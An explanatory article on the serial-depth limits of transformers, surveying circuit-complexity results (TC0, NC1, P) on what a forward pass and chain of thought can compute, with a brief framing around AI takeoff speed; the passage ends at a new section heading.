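# Chain of thought and the serial-depth limit of transformers: what the theory shows and whether it bears on takeoff

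## What are serial depth, chain of thought and takeoff?

Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a large language model writes, and then reads back, before it gives its final answer. Nearly all such models are transformers, a type of neural network that does a fixed number of sequential computing steps for each piece of text it produces. A model that must answer at once has only those steps, however hard the question. Writing intermediate text gives it more, and computer scientists have proved theorems about how much more. Some writers on AI think this removed a structural limit on what language models can work out. If they are right, chain of thought bears on an older dispute about how quickly AI might go from human ability to something far beyond it.

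### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of typically a few thousand numbers) and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which updates every vector.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes a transformer layer as having two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. For each position, it compares a "query" vector with the "key" vector at every position, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the "value" vectors. The feed-forward part then transforms each position's vector separately. In models that generate text, a mask blocks attention to later positions, so the vector at position 12 can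 draw only on positions 1 to 12.

A forward pass is one run of the network from bottom layer to top. At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the network picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, explain that such models are usually called autoregressive because each sampled symbol becomes part of the next input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this loop as a recursion. If f maps a text x to its next token, then f⁰(x) = x and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)), where the dot joins two strings.

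The recursion is the same for every token. A chain of thought is the series of tokens the model produces before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model whose developer has used reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) to make it use long chains of thought. The first was OpenAI's o1, in September 2024.

### Total work and serial depth

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Washing sixty dirty plates has a serial depth of one, because no plate has to wait for another. The job takes one person an hour, but sixty people at sixty sinks can finish it in a minute. A treasure hunt with sixty clues, where each clue gives the hiding place of the next, has a serial depth of sixty. It might also take one person an hour, but sixty people would finish it no sooner.

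It isn't always obvious whether the steps of a task must be done in order. Adding 1,024 numbers on a pocket calculator takes 1,023 steps in a row, but enough people working together could finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. A single ball may bounce many times in ten seconds, but a formula for the reflections gives its final position directly. With five balls, each collision depends on earlier ones, and in general nobody knows how to calculate the final positions without working through the collisions in order. The serial depth of a problem is therefore the depth of the best method for solving it, which may not have been found yet.

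### Counting the paths

The computation inside a transformer can be pictured as a grid, with token positions as columns from left to right and layers as rows from bottom to top. The vector in row 5, column 12 is computed only from the row 4 vectors in columns 1 to 12. Each step in a chain of dependent steps therefore goes up one row, either in the same column or to a column further right. In a network with L layers, such a chain can have at most L steps.

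The length of the input doesn't change this count. A prompt of 100,000 tokens gives the model many more columns than a prompt of ten, and therefore much more total work, but the same number of rows.

A transformer can return to its first layer only by writing a token. The result of one pass through all L layers then becomes the input to the next pass, so writing T tokens allows a chain of about L × T steps. A network with 60 layers can perform up to about 600,000 steps in sequence if it writes 10,000 tokens, but only 60 if it answers at once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison, treating L as a constant. Without chain of thought, depth limits the number of serial computations, while T intermediate steps allow T of them.

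This is a ceiling, and real chains will probably fall short of it. Some tokens only restate the question or complete a sentence. Each restart also passes on little information, because a token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers. Later columns can still reach those numbers through attention, but only from one row higher up. In the 60-layer network, a result in row 50 can feed row 51 of a later column, which leaves ten rows to build on it. To build on the result with all 60 rows, the model has to write it out in tokens.

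Layers are a rough unit, since one layer contains a good deal of arithmetic. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, counts elementary operations instead. An operation on two numbers, or a function of one, has depth 1, so a sum of n numbers has depth log₂ n, as with the roomful of people. A forward pass of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a depth of at most 4,490 in the smallest version analysed and 11,662 in the largest. Doubling the length of the input adds only 8 to the first figure and 20 to the second. The paper uses the name opaque serial depth for the longest serial computation a model can do without passing through readable intermediate steps. For an ordinary transformer, that is the depth of one forward pass.

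Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer: L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17), where L is the number of layers, d the length of each vector and S the length of the input. For 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × 82 = 4,920. They find that this depth has grown slowly in open-weight models over recent years, and that no open model with chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Developers have added serial computation by having models write more, so nearly all the recent growth in L × T has been in T.

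Two kinds of design break the pattern. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same layers several times before it outputs a token. A latent-reasoning model feeds an internal vector back to the bottom row in place of a token, so it can take all L × T steps without writing any text a person could read.

### Circuits and their classes

To prove what such a network can or cannot compute, theorists use a measure of difficulty from Boolean circuit theory that doesn't depend on the details of one architecture. A Boolean circuit is a set of gates connected by wires, with no loops, where each gate takes in bits and puts out one bit by a rule such as AND, OR or NOT. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth, the simplest form of serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

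A single circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, with one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They usually require polynomial size, meaning no more than about nᵏ gates for some fixed k. Without that limit, depth would mean little, because a lookup table with an entry for every possible input could answer any question with very little serial work. For 100-bit inputs, such a table would need more than 10³⁰ entries.

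| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, whose AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs | Adding two whole numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which put out 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Parity: is the number of 1s in the input odd? |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size with two-input gates, whose depth grows as log n | Finding the final order of five cups after n shuffles |
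| P | An ordinary computer, in a number of steps polynomial in n | Circuit value: given a circuit and its inputs, what is the output? |
| P/poly | Circuits of polynomial size and any depth, with a free choice of circuit for each n | Any yes-or-no question whose answer depends only on the length of the input |

Tracking the cups is an example of a problem in NC1. Each shuffle rearranges five cups, and two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single one. So we can combine shuffles 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on in parallel, then combine the results in pairs, and find the final order after n shuffles in about log₂ n rounds. Circuit value seems harder to parallelize. The obvious method evaluates the given circuit level by level, and nobody has found a general shortcut.

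P/poly looks odd because it allows any polynomial-size circuit for each input length. An example is the question "does the nth computer program on some list ever halt?", with n given as a string of n ones. For each n the answer is a single fixed bit, so a trivial circuit can output it, but no algorithm can find the right bit for every n. P/poly comes up because some theorems about transformers let the network vary with the length of the input.

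Each class in the table lies inside the next, at least if a single program can generate the circuits of the first three for every length, but not every class has been proved strictly smaller than the next. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) cites the classic 1984 result that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. TC0 circuits can, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. The halting question separates P from P/poly. No one has proved that TC0 is strictly smaller than P, so as far as anyone has shown, fixed-depth circuits with majority gates could do everything in P.

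*The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes that nobody knows whether TC0 contains even all the regular languages, though NC1 does. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one reading. Most theorists believe that the gaps between such classes are real. Liu and colleagues, whose whole argument depends on one of these gaps, acknowledge that this is an unproven belief, like P ≠ NP.

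Under common assumptions about numerical precision, a single forward pass can compute only functions in TC0. It therefore cannot follow the cups through arbitrarily many shuffles unless TC0 = NC1, and Merrill and Sabharwal attach the same kind of condition to their own claims. The theorems also concern expressivity, meaning which functions a network can compute under some setting of its weights. They do not establish whether training would find that setting.

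### Time horizon and takeoff

Circuit classes describe what happens as problems grow without limit. To describe what an actual model can do, researchers often use its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. The best-known series of these measurements comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models. Time horizons don't measure serial depth, because two hours of human work may be forty small jobs that can be done in any order or one long argument.

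Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts hours to months, and a slow one lasts years. People also use "fast" and "slow" to mean sudden and gradual, so a takeoff can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a discussion of Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff, describes the gradual version as a feedback loop in which AI systems help a little with AI research, then a lot, and progress speeds up along the way. In the sudden version, a single insight takes AI from far below human ability to human level or past it, with no stages between.

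Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected the step from there to superintelligence to take one to twelve months. His model is a gradual one, but most of that last range counts as fast by the definition above. Some disputes about takeoff speed are about which starting point to measure from.

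Chain of thought removes the fixed limit on how many steps a transformer can take in sequence, which at first looks like the single insight that a sudden takeoff requires. But each added step is another chance to make a mistake. Does removing the limit make a fast takeoff more likely if long chains of reasoning tend to fail?

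## What can a transformer not compute in a single pass?

The first proofs about the limits of a forward pass used a simplification called hard attention. An attention head (one of several units in a layer that each compute their own weighted average) normally spreads its weight over many positions, but under hard attention it puts all its weight on the position with the highest score. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that a transformer with hard attention cannot compute parity on long strings, whatever its parameters.

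Hahn fixes a small share of the bits, say 10%, at values that give them the highest attention scores. Each head in the first layer then depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Hahn repeats this for every layer, after which the network's answer depends on only a constant number of the free bits, however long the string is. But flipping any single bit changes the parity, so the network must get some answers wrong for long enough strings. The same argument applies to checking whether nested brackets match, and it relies on no unproven assumptions.

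But real attention can average, which makes counting easy. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, studied a version in which positions that tie for the highest score share the weight equally. If all positions tie, the head returns the fraction of bits that are 1, and the feed-forward part can compare that fraction with one half. One layer can therefore tell whether most of the bits are 1, which no AC0 circuit can do. It can also compute parity by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd.

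Hahn's result for ordinary soft attention is weaker. Changing one symbol out of n moves the network's final vector by an amount that shrinks as 1/n. With the weights held fixed, odd and even strings therefore become harder to tell apart as they grow, and the network's predictions approach chance. This limits how confidently a network can answer, but leaves open which problems soft attention can solve.

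### Why a fixed stack of layers stays in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, gave a general answer, the TC0 limit mentioned in the previous section. Their main assumption limits precision. For an input of n tokens, every vector in the network must fit into some constant multiple of log n bits. That is enough to store a few positions (naming one of 131,072 positions takes 17 bits) but too little to store the whole input.

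The proof turns each part of a layer into a shallow circuit, mainly by using lookup tables. Any function of k bits can be written as a lookup table only three levels deep, with NOT gates for the inputs, one AND gate for each possible input pattern and one OR gate for each output bit. The table needs 2ᵏ AND gates, which is far too many in general but polynomial in n when k is c × log₂ n for a constant c, because 2ᵏ then equals nᶜ. With n = 1,024 and k = 20, the table has about a million AND gates, or n².

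Now take one attention head at one position:

1. It scores this position's vector against every other. Each score depends on two short vectors, so a table can compute it, and all the tables work at the same time. This takes 3 levels.
2. It adds up the n scores. A table can't do this, because the sum depends on all n positions at once, but a circuit with majority gates can do it in some fixed number of levels, s.
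3. It divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the corresponding vector, again with tables. This takes 3 levels.
4. It adds up the n results, which takes another s levels.

The feed-forward part takes only a few short vectors as input, so one more table of 3 levels handles it. A layer therefore needs 9 + 2s levels, and a network with d layers needs 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where the extra 3 levels turn the tokens into vectors. This formula doesn't include the length of the input, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper. If s were 10, a 60-layer network would become a circuit 1,743 levels deep, whether the prompt had ten tokens or ten million.

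The circuit in this proof is much larger than any real network. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so its table would have 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ rows. For an input of 131,072 tokens, that is roughly n³⁸⁵⁵, which is polynomial only in a technical sense. The proof is still valid, since an upper bound can be loose. But a circuit that size could compute many functions that no 60-layer model can, so the theorem rules out little at practical scale.

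Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, removed the need for tables by showing that fixed-depth threshold circuits can do a transformer's arithmetic directly. He computes the exponentials in soft attention with a truncated series. His result holds even if the numbers have polynomially many bits. He assumes that the hardware adds n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues argue for rounding after each addition, and their tighter bound of AC0 applies when each number has only a constant number of bits.

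### What TC0 contains

TC0 includes many operations despite its fixed depth. Chiang's list includes adding, comparing, multiplying and dividing whole numbers, finding the largest of n numbers, and adding or multiplying n numbers together. Counting is a special case of adding. Sorting is also possible, because a circuit can compare every pair of items at the same time and then count how many are smaller than each item, which gives that item's place in the sorted list.

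A single pass could in principle multiply two numbers of a thousand digits each. It probably can't work out whether a formula built from true, false, AND, OR, NOT and brackets is true, which is Chiang's example and looks easier. A transformer can check in one pass that the brackets match, but evaluating the formula is NC1-complete.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class easily converts into it, so if TC0 contained one complete problem for NC1, it would contain all of NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal use this reasoning in their two papers, on parallelism and on chain of thought, to identify problems that a transformer can't solve in a single pass. The table lists some of them, along with Chiang's formulas and the shuffled cups from the previous section. NL, in the second row, is the class of problems that a machine with very little memory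 can solve if it is allowed to guess.

| Problem | Complete for | A single pass cannot solve it if |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the order of five cups after n shuffles; evaluating a true-or-false formula | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Finding out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Evaluating a general circuit; checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent | P | TC0 ≠ P |
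| Finding out whether any choice of true and false satisfies a formula | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |

Each condition is easier to believe than the one above it because the classes are nested, so if TC0 differs from NC1, it also differs from all the others. A model is most likely to encounter the problems at the top, but the claim that a transformer can't solve those in a single pass depends on the strongest conjecture.

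### Five cups and 1,024 shuffles

The cups example shows that the theorem may matter little in practice. Suppose a prompt lists 1,024 shuffles of five cups and asks for the final order. Following the cups one shuffle at a time takes 1,024 steps. But a network that merges each neighbouring pair of shuffles into one has 512 left after one round, 256 after two, and one after log₂ 1,024 = 10 rounds.

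In each round, attention fetches the partner's shuffle, and the feed-forward part looks up the combination in a table. Five cups have 120 possible orders, so the table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. If a round takes two layers, 20 layers can combine 1,024 shuffles in 10 rounds. A 60-layer network could do 30 rounds, enough for about a billion shuffles, which is far more than fit into a prompt of 131,072 tokens.

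If TC0 ≠ NC1, however, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the problem for every n. The two claims are consistent because log₂ n grows without limit, but very slowly. The theorem implies that some input length is too long for a 60-layer model, but that length may be longer than any prompt anyone will write. How many such steps real models manage in one pass has to be measured, and a later section covers those measurements.

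The number five matters here because fixed depth is enough for four cups. A 1986 theorem by David Barrington explains the difference. Suppose one list of shuffles applies the rearrangement a if statement A is true and leaves the cups alone if A is false, and a second list does the same with b for statement B. We then perform the first list, the second list, a list that undoes the first, and a list that undoes the second. If either statement is false, the shuffles cancel out. If both are true, the cups end up in the order that "a, b, undo a, undo b" produces.

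With five cups, a and b can be chosen so that this result can serve as the a or b of a larger formula. The construction can then be nested to any depth, so any formula in NC1 can be written as a list of shuffles. Each nested AND makes the list about four times as long, so a formula of depth log n still gives a polynomial-length list. With four or fewer cups, the result always becomes "no change" after a few levels of nesting.

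### Problems that pairing doesn't help with

Pairing works for cups because a network can combine shuffles 501 and 502 before computing where the cups are after shuffle 500. The combination is one of 120 possible rearrangements, so it is small enough to store.

By contrast, a network evaluating a general circuit 1,024 levels deep and 1,000 wires wide cannot easily combine levels in advance. To combine levels 501 and 502 before computing level 500, it would need to store their joint effect on every possible input, and 1,000 wires can carry 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Nobody knows a summary that is both short and correct in general. Working through the levels in order takes about 1,024 steps, so a 60-layer network that handled one level per layer would complete only 60 of them.

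Another example is repeated squaring, where you square a number x, keep the remainder after dividing by a large number N, and repeat this on the result, for T rounds in all. Each round needs only a multiplication and a division, both of which are in TC0. Combining the rounds gives x raised to the power 2ᵀ, but for large T that exponent is too big for this to help. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can shrink the exponent and reach the answer in far fewer steps, but factoring a large N is itself thought to be very hard. Cryptographers have used this to design puzzles that take a predictable amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them.

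Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if depth that grows as some power of log n is not enough to solve it. By this standard the shuffled cups are a parallel problem, even though fixed depth cannot solve them. Their simplest serial example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so the rule has eight cases, but predicting the row after many updates is as hard as any problem in P.

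They also point out that this is a claim about the worst case. Most instances in practice may have parallel solutions, and an approximate answer may be good enough. A single pass does not necessarily fail on every question about bouncing balls or mathematics just because some version of the problem is inherently serial.

### Shortcuts that training finds

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* studies networks that avoid taking the steps one by one, which it calls shortcuts. Automata are machines with a fixed number of states that move from state to state as they read symbols. Parity needs two states and the five cups need 120. A shortcut gives the same answers as the automaton over T symbols with far fewer than T layers. It must also have polynomial width, since otherwise it could just memorise every possible input.

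The paper proves that every automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows as log T, built with the same pairing trick as for the cups. Many also have a shortcut whose depth doesn't grow with T. These automata break down into counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that a symbol can overwrite, and one layer can simulate either kind of component. The remaining automata contain something like the shuffles of five objects, and they have a fixed-depth shortcut only if TC0 = NC1.

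These proofs don't cover training, so the researchers also trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. Training used at most a million of the 2¹⁰⁰ or more possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorised the answers. For every automaton, including the one for five objects, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The more complicated automata needed deeper networks, as the theory predicts.

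Strobl and colleagues report that, in an earlier set of experiments, transformers failed to learn parity even on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The shortcuts paper suggests that the training signal may explain the difference in results. Its networks were trained with the correct state given at every position, while in other set-ups networks have to infer the states from less direct information.

The shortcuts were also fragile. Accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, and for parity it also fell on strings with an unusual proportion of 1s. The network probably counts the 1s and has memorised which totals are odd, so it has no learned answer for a new total. A recurrent network, which updates a state one symbol at a time, kept perfect accuracy in these tests. So did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states and to give more weight to recent tokens.

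A shallow solution usually exists at realistic input lengths, but training may find one that works only on inputs like those in the training data. This seems to me the more practical worry about a single pass.

### What the limit assumes

Precision matters less than it first seems. Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, but theorists let the number grow as log n because, as Strobl and colleagues explain, attention weights of 1/n would otherwise round to zero on long inputs. Chiang's result shows that polynomially many bits make no difference either.

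Merrill and colleagues showed that a transformer with unlimited precision can solve any problem, including ones that no algorithm can solve, if its feed-forward part may compute any function. Their construction gives each position its own prime number p (2, 3, 5 and so on) and adds up 1/p for every position that holds a 1. The string 101 gives 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and since 10 = 2 × 5, the denominator shows that the first and third bits are 1s. A single fraction therefore holds the whole input, and the feed-forward part can compute the answer from it. Chiang proved that with an ordinary feed-forward part, transformers with the same tie-sharing attention and exact fractions stay in TC0, provided they leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

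The limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass depend mostly on the assumption of fixed depth. If the number of layers can grow as log n for inputs of length n, a transformer can simulate any automaton. If it can grow with a circuit's depth, the transformer can evaluate the circuit level by level. But developers choose the number of layers before training, and the same network then has to handle both short and long inputs.

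The theorem also requires inputs of unbounded length. If inputs have a maximum length, a large enough lookup table can solve every problem, so the classes no longer differ. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their negative results apply only to long enough inputs and exact solutions, so a transformer may solve small instances easily.

The first row of the table also depends on the unproven conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. Hahn pointed out that proving soft attention unable to evaluate formulas would settle a long-open question of the same kind. The third row would remain a limit even if TC0 = NC1, unless TC0 = P as well.

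No transformer can compute permanents of every size in a single pass, and this limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. The permanent of a matrix is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof that it lies outside the strictest version of TC0, in which a very fast program must be able to describe the circuit for each input length. Chiang placed transformers inside that same version. This tells us little about serial depth, however, because the best known methods for the permanent take exponential time, so writing out intermediate steps wouldn't make it practical either.

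All of these theorems are about a network that answers as soon as it has read its input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their set-up doesn't cover a transformer that conditions on its own earlier output. Chatbots do this whenever they write more than one token.

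## What do written intermediate steps add, and how many are needed?

Li and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can evaluate a circuit of any depth if it writes one token for every gate and can read those tokens back. Their construction is simple enough to follow by hand.

### One token for each gate

The construction starts with a circuit of NOT and AND gates, which are enough to build any other circuit. It numbers the inputs first, then the gates, so each gate comes after everything that feeds it. The network writes the value of one gate per token, in that order.

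Take a circuit that tells whether two bits differ, which is parity for strings of length two. One version has seven gates. For the input 1, 0 the network reads positions 1 and 2 and writes the other seven:

| Position | What it holds | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First input | 1 |
| 2 | Second input | 0 |
| 3 | 1 AND 2 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT 3 | 1 |
| 5 | NOT 1 | 0 |
| 6 | NOT 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 AND 6 | 0 |
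| 8 | NOT 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 AND 8 | 1 |

The last token is the answer: the bits differ. To write it, the network runs on the eight tokens before it, and the vector at position 8 has to produce the result. That vector holds the token at position 8 together with some position information, which the designer fixed in advance. It consists of the position's own number (8), the type of the next gate (AND) and the numbers of that gate's two inputs (4 and 8). The forward pass then goes as follows:

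1. The first attention layer compares the number 4 with the number of every position and copies the bit it finds at position 4, which is 1.
2. The second attention layer does the same with the number 8 and again copies a 1.
3. The feed-forward part of the second layer computes max(0, 1 − a − c) + max(0, a + b + c − 2). Here a and b are the two bits, and c is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. The result is 0 + 1 = 1.
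4. The network outputs 1, which becomes position 9.

Soft attention normally spreads its weight over many positions, but the lookup in steps 1 and 2 needs all of it on one. Li and colleagues write position numbers as strings of +1s and −1s and arrange the sum so that it ends at 0 if every digit matches and at the lowest number the network can store if any digit doesn't. The exponential of 0 is 1, and the exponential of that lowest number rounds to 0, so all the weight goes to the right position. This works even if the network can store only multiples of 0.25 between −3.75 and 3.75.

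Once the network has written a gate's value, that value enters the bottom row like any other input, however deep in the circuit the gate was. The circuit in the previous section with 1,024 levels and 1,000 wires has about a million gates. The two-layer network, with vectors of only 66 numbers, evaluates all 1,024 levels by writing about a million tokens.

A larger network should need far fewer tokens. Li and colleagues also prove that if vector size can grow polynomially with input length, and precision logarithmically, each written token can carry the result of any TC0 computation on everything before it. In the example, a 60-layer network might compute 50 levels of the circuit in one pass and then need to record 1,000 wire values. At 17 bits per token, that takes 59 tokens, so 21 such rounds cover the circuit in about 1,200 tokens.

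The construction encodes the circuit's wiring in the position vectors, so whoever builds the network must already know the circuit, and each input length has its own network. That is why the theorem matches chains of polynomial length with P/poly, a class that allows a different circuit for each input length.

### Writing down where the cups are

Tracking the five cups takes much less than a gate-by-gate simulation. Suppose the cups start in the order ABCDE. The first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2, the second moves the last cup to the front, and the third swaps places 3 and 5. A model that writes the order after each shuffle produces BACDE, EBACD, EBDCA. Each new order depends only on the previous order and the next shuffle, so one pass has to fetch those two items and look up their combination in a table of 14,400 entries.

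The chain for 1,024 shuffles has 1,024 entries. It takes 1,024 tokens if the vocabulary has a token for each of the 120 orders, 5,120 if each entry spells out the five letters, and 7,168 in the format Li and colleagues used in their experiments, which adds a bracket on each side. The chain grows in proportion to the number of shuffles, and the network's depth stays the same.

A large model could in principle combine all 1,024 shuffles by pairing them in 20 layers, without writing anything. It could also mix the two methods. If it combined eight shuffles in each pass, it would write 128 orders, or 640 letters. But the written chain needs no new ability as the list of shuffles grows, while pairing needs more layers each time the list doubles.

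### What Li and colleagues found in small networks

Li and colleagues trained transformers of various depths from scratch on four tasks, for up to a million training steps each, with fresh random examples at every step. Some networks learned to answer directly and others to write a chain. A third group answered directly but received "hints" in training: they had to predict the correct partial result at each position of the input. Li and colleagues included the hints because a chain also gives a network more information to learn from, which alone might explain an improvement.

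| Task | What the chain contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 2 or 7 | The running total | Shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths; chains did much better on long inputs |
| Combining shuffles of five objects | The order so far | Mostly about 20% without a chain, which is what guessing gives; only networks with a chain solved it |
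| Repeated squaring with remainders, using prime numbers below 1,000 | Each successive square | Hard to learn without a chain; one layer was enough with one |
| Evaluating a random circuit | Each gate's type, two input values and output | Chains beat hints, most of all in shallow networks |

The scoring was stricter for chains, which counted as correct only if the network predicted every token, while the other networks needed only the right final answer.

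The best networks in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, which had up to 16 layers, learned to track five objects without writing anything. The 20% on shuffles doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Li and colleagues concentrated on shallow networks and spread each shuffle over seven tokens, which probably made the task harder. So their experiment is good evidence that a chain can replace depth, but weaker evidence that a deep network needs one. Their evidence from repeated squaring is also limited. Cryptographers conjecture that repeated squaring needs one step per squaring for certain products of two large primes, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that their small numbers don't meet those conditions.

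### From a few tokens to polynomially many

How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. A chain with a fixed number of tokens doesn't change the transformer's circuit class because, as *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) points out, running a network a fixed number of times is still a shallow circuit.

Letting the number of tokens grow as log n doesn't help either. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten intermediate tokens, each of them 0 or 1. Only 1,024 different chains are possible, so a circuit can try them all at once. For each chain, it checks whether the network would have written each token after the ones before it, and it outputs the answer from the chain that passes. This adds a few levels and multiplies the size by about n, so the computation stays in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had a looser bound for chains of this length,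 the class L, which contains the problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only as log n.

As with the single pass, the theorem is about growth, so it implies little about a chain of ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ such chains, and no real circuit could try them all. Writing ten intermediate tokens and an answer also lets a 60-layer model apply 660 layers in sequence instead of 60. Short chains may well be useful in practice even though they don't move a model into a larger complexity class.

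With about n written tokens, the model can recognise every regular language, including the shuffled cups. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this with a single network that works for inputs of all lengths, which Li and colleagues' construction doesn't provide. To compute the next state after writing 500 of them, the network needs the latest state, which is the last token, and input symbol 501. It can't store an address for every position, so it has to count the states it has written to find that symbol.

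Attention can count, but only as a fraction. A head that spreads its weight evenly over i positions and looks for the start symbol returns 1/i. The same count therefore shows up with different denominators at different positions, and the network can't compare them directly. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, the rescaling step mentioned earlier. They rescale the four numbers (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length one, which cancels the i and leaves a vector that depends only on x. If two such vectors stand for the counts q and k, their match score is

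(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. Attention can then pick out the position with the right count.

The margin shrinks as the counts grow, though. For counts of 3 and 4 the score is 0.997. For 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by about five parts in ten trillion, a difference 16-bit arithmetic can't represent. The proof therefore assumes that attention always goes to the highest score, with ties sharing the weight, and that precision grows in proportion to log n.

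It also assumes an architecture called projected pre-norm, in which each part of a layer selects a piece of the vector and rescales only that piece. A standard transformer rescales the whole vector before each part. The proof about P assumes that each position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, which is another departure from the standard design. These assumptions matter only for the results about what chains can do, because Merrill and Sabharwal's limits on chains hold with or without them.

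The extension to P uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. The transformer simulates t machine steps by writing t tokens, one per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. The transformer doesn't write out the tape itself, so to find out what a cell contains, it adds up the moves to get the current location, then looks for the latest token that recorded a write there.

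In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens by computing n + t passes, each of which looks back over at most n + t positions. This takes about (n + t)² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. If t is polynomial in n, the number of steps is too, so chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P.

| Tokens written | Enough for | Not enough for |
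|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, or about log n | Problems in TC0 | The five cups, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| About n | Every regular language; anything a Turing machine does in n steps | Problems that need much more than n² time, or more memory than about n |
| About n² | Finding a route through a network of one-way streets | Problems that need much more than n⁴ time |
| Any polynomial | Everything in P | Anything outside P |

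*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of chain-of-thought steps lets transformers solve strictly more problems.

### Arithmetic, tables and Turing completeness

According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets a transformer do a kind of modular arithmetic that it probably can't do in a single pass. Li and colleagues report that Feng's group also solved a P-complete problem this way, in networks whose vectors have a fixed length.

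In arithmetic, the length of the chain depends heavily on what the model writes at each step. Suppose an expression joins 100 numbers with 99 operations. A model that copies out the whole remaining expression after each operation writes 99² = 9,801 tokens if each number is one token. A model that writes only the new value each time writes 99 tokens, but each step is harder because the model has to work out which parts of the expression it has already used.

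Dynamic programming is another method that converts easily into a chain. It solves a problem by filling in a table of smaller problems, where each entry depends on a few earlier ones. For example, to find how many single-letter changes separate two strings, the table has an entry for each pairing of a beginning of one string with a beginning of the other, and each entry depends on three neighbours. The model can write the table row by row, looking up those three values in each pass. But two 1,000-letter strings need a million entries, so a chain that is possible in theory can still take a great deal of computation.

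Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved the oldest result of this kind in 2019. They showed that transformers with hard attention are Turing complete if the number of steps is unlimited, meaning they can solve any problem that an algorithm can solve. Their network uses numbers of unlimited precision, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that it also needs position information, such as the position number i itself, that grows without limit and that layer normalisation would destroy. A real model has a maximum context length, so it is not Turing complete. The later theorems are more useful because they give the number of tokens needed.

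### How short a chain can be

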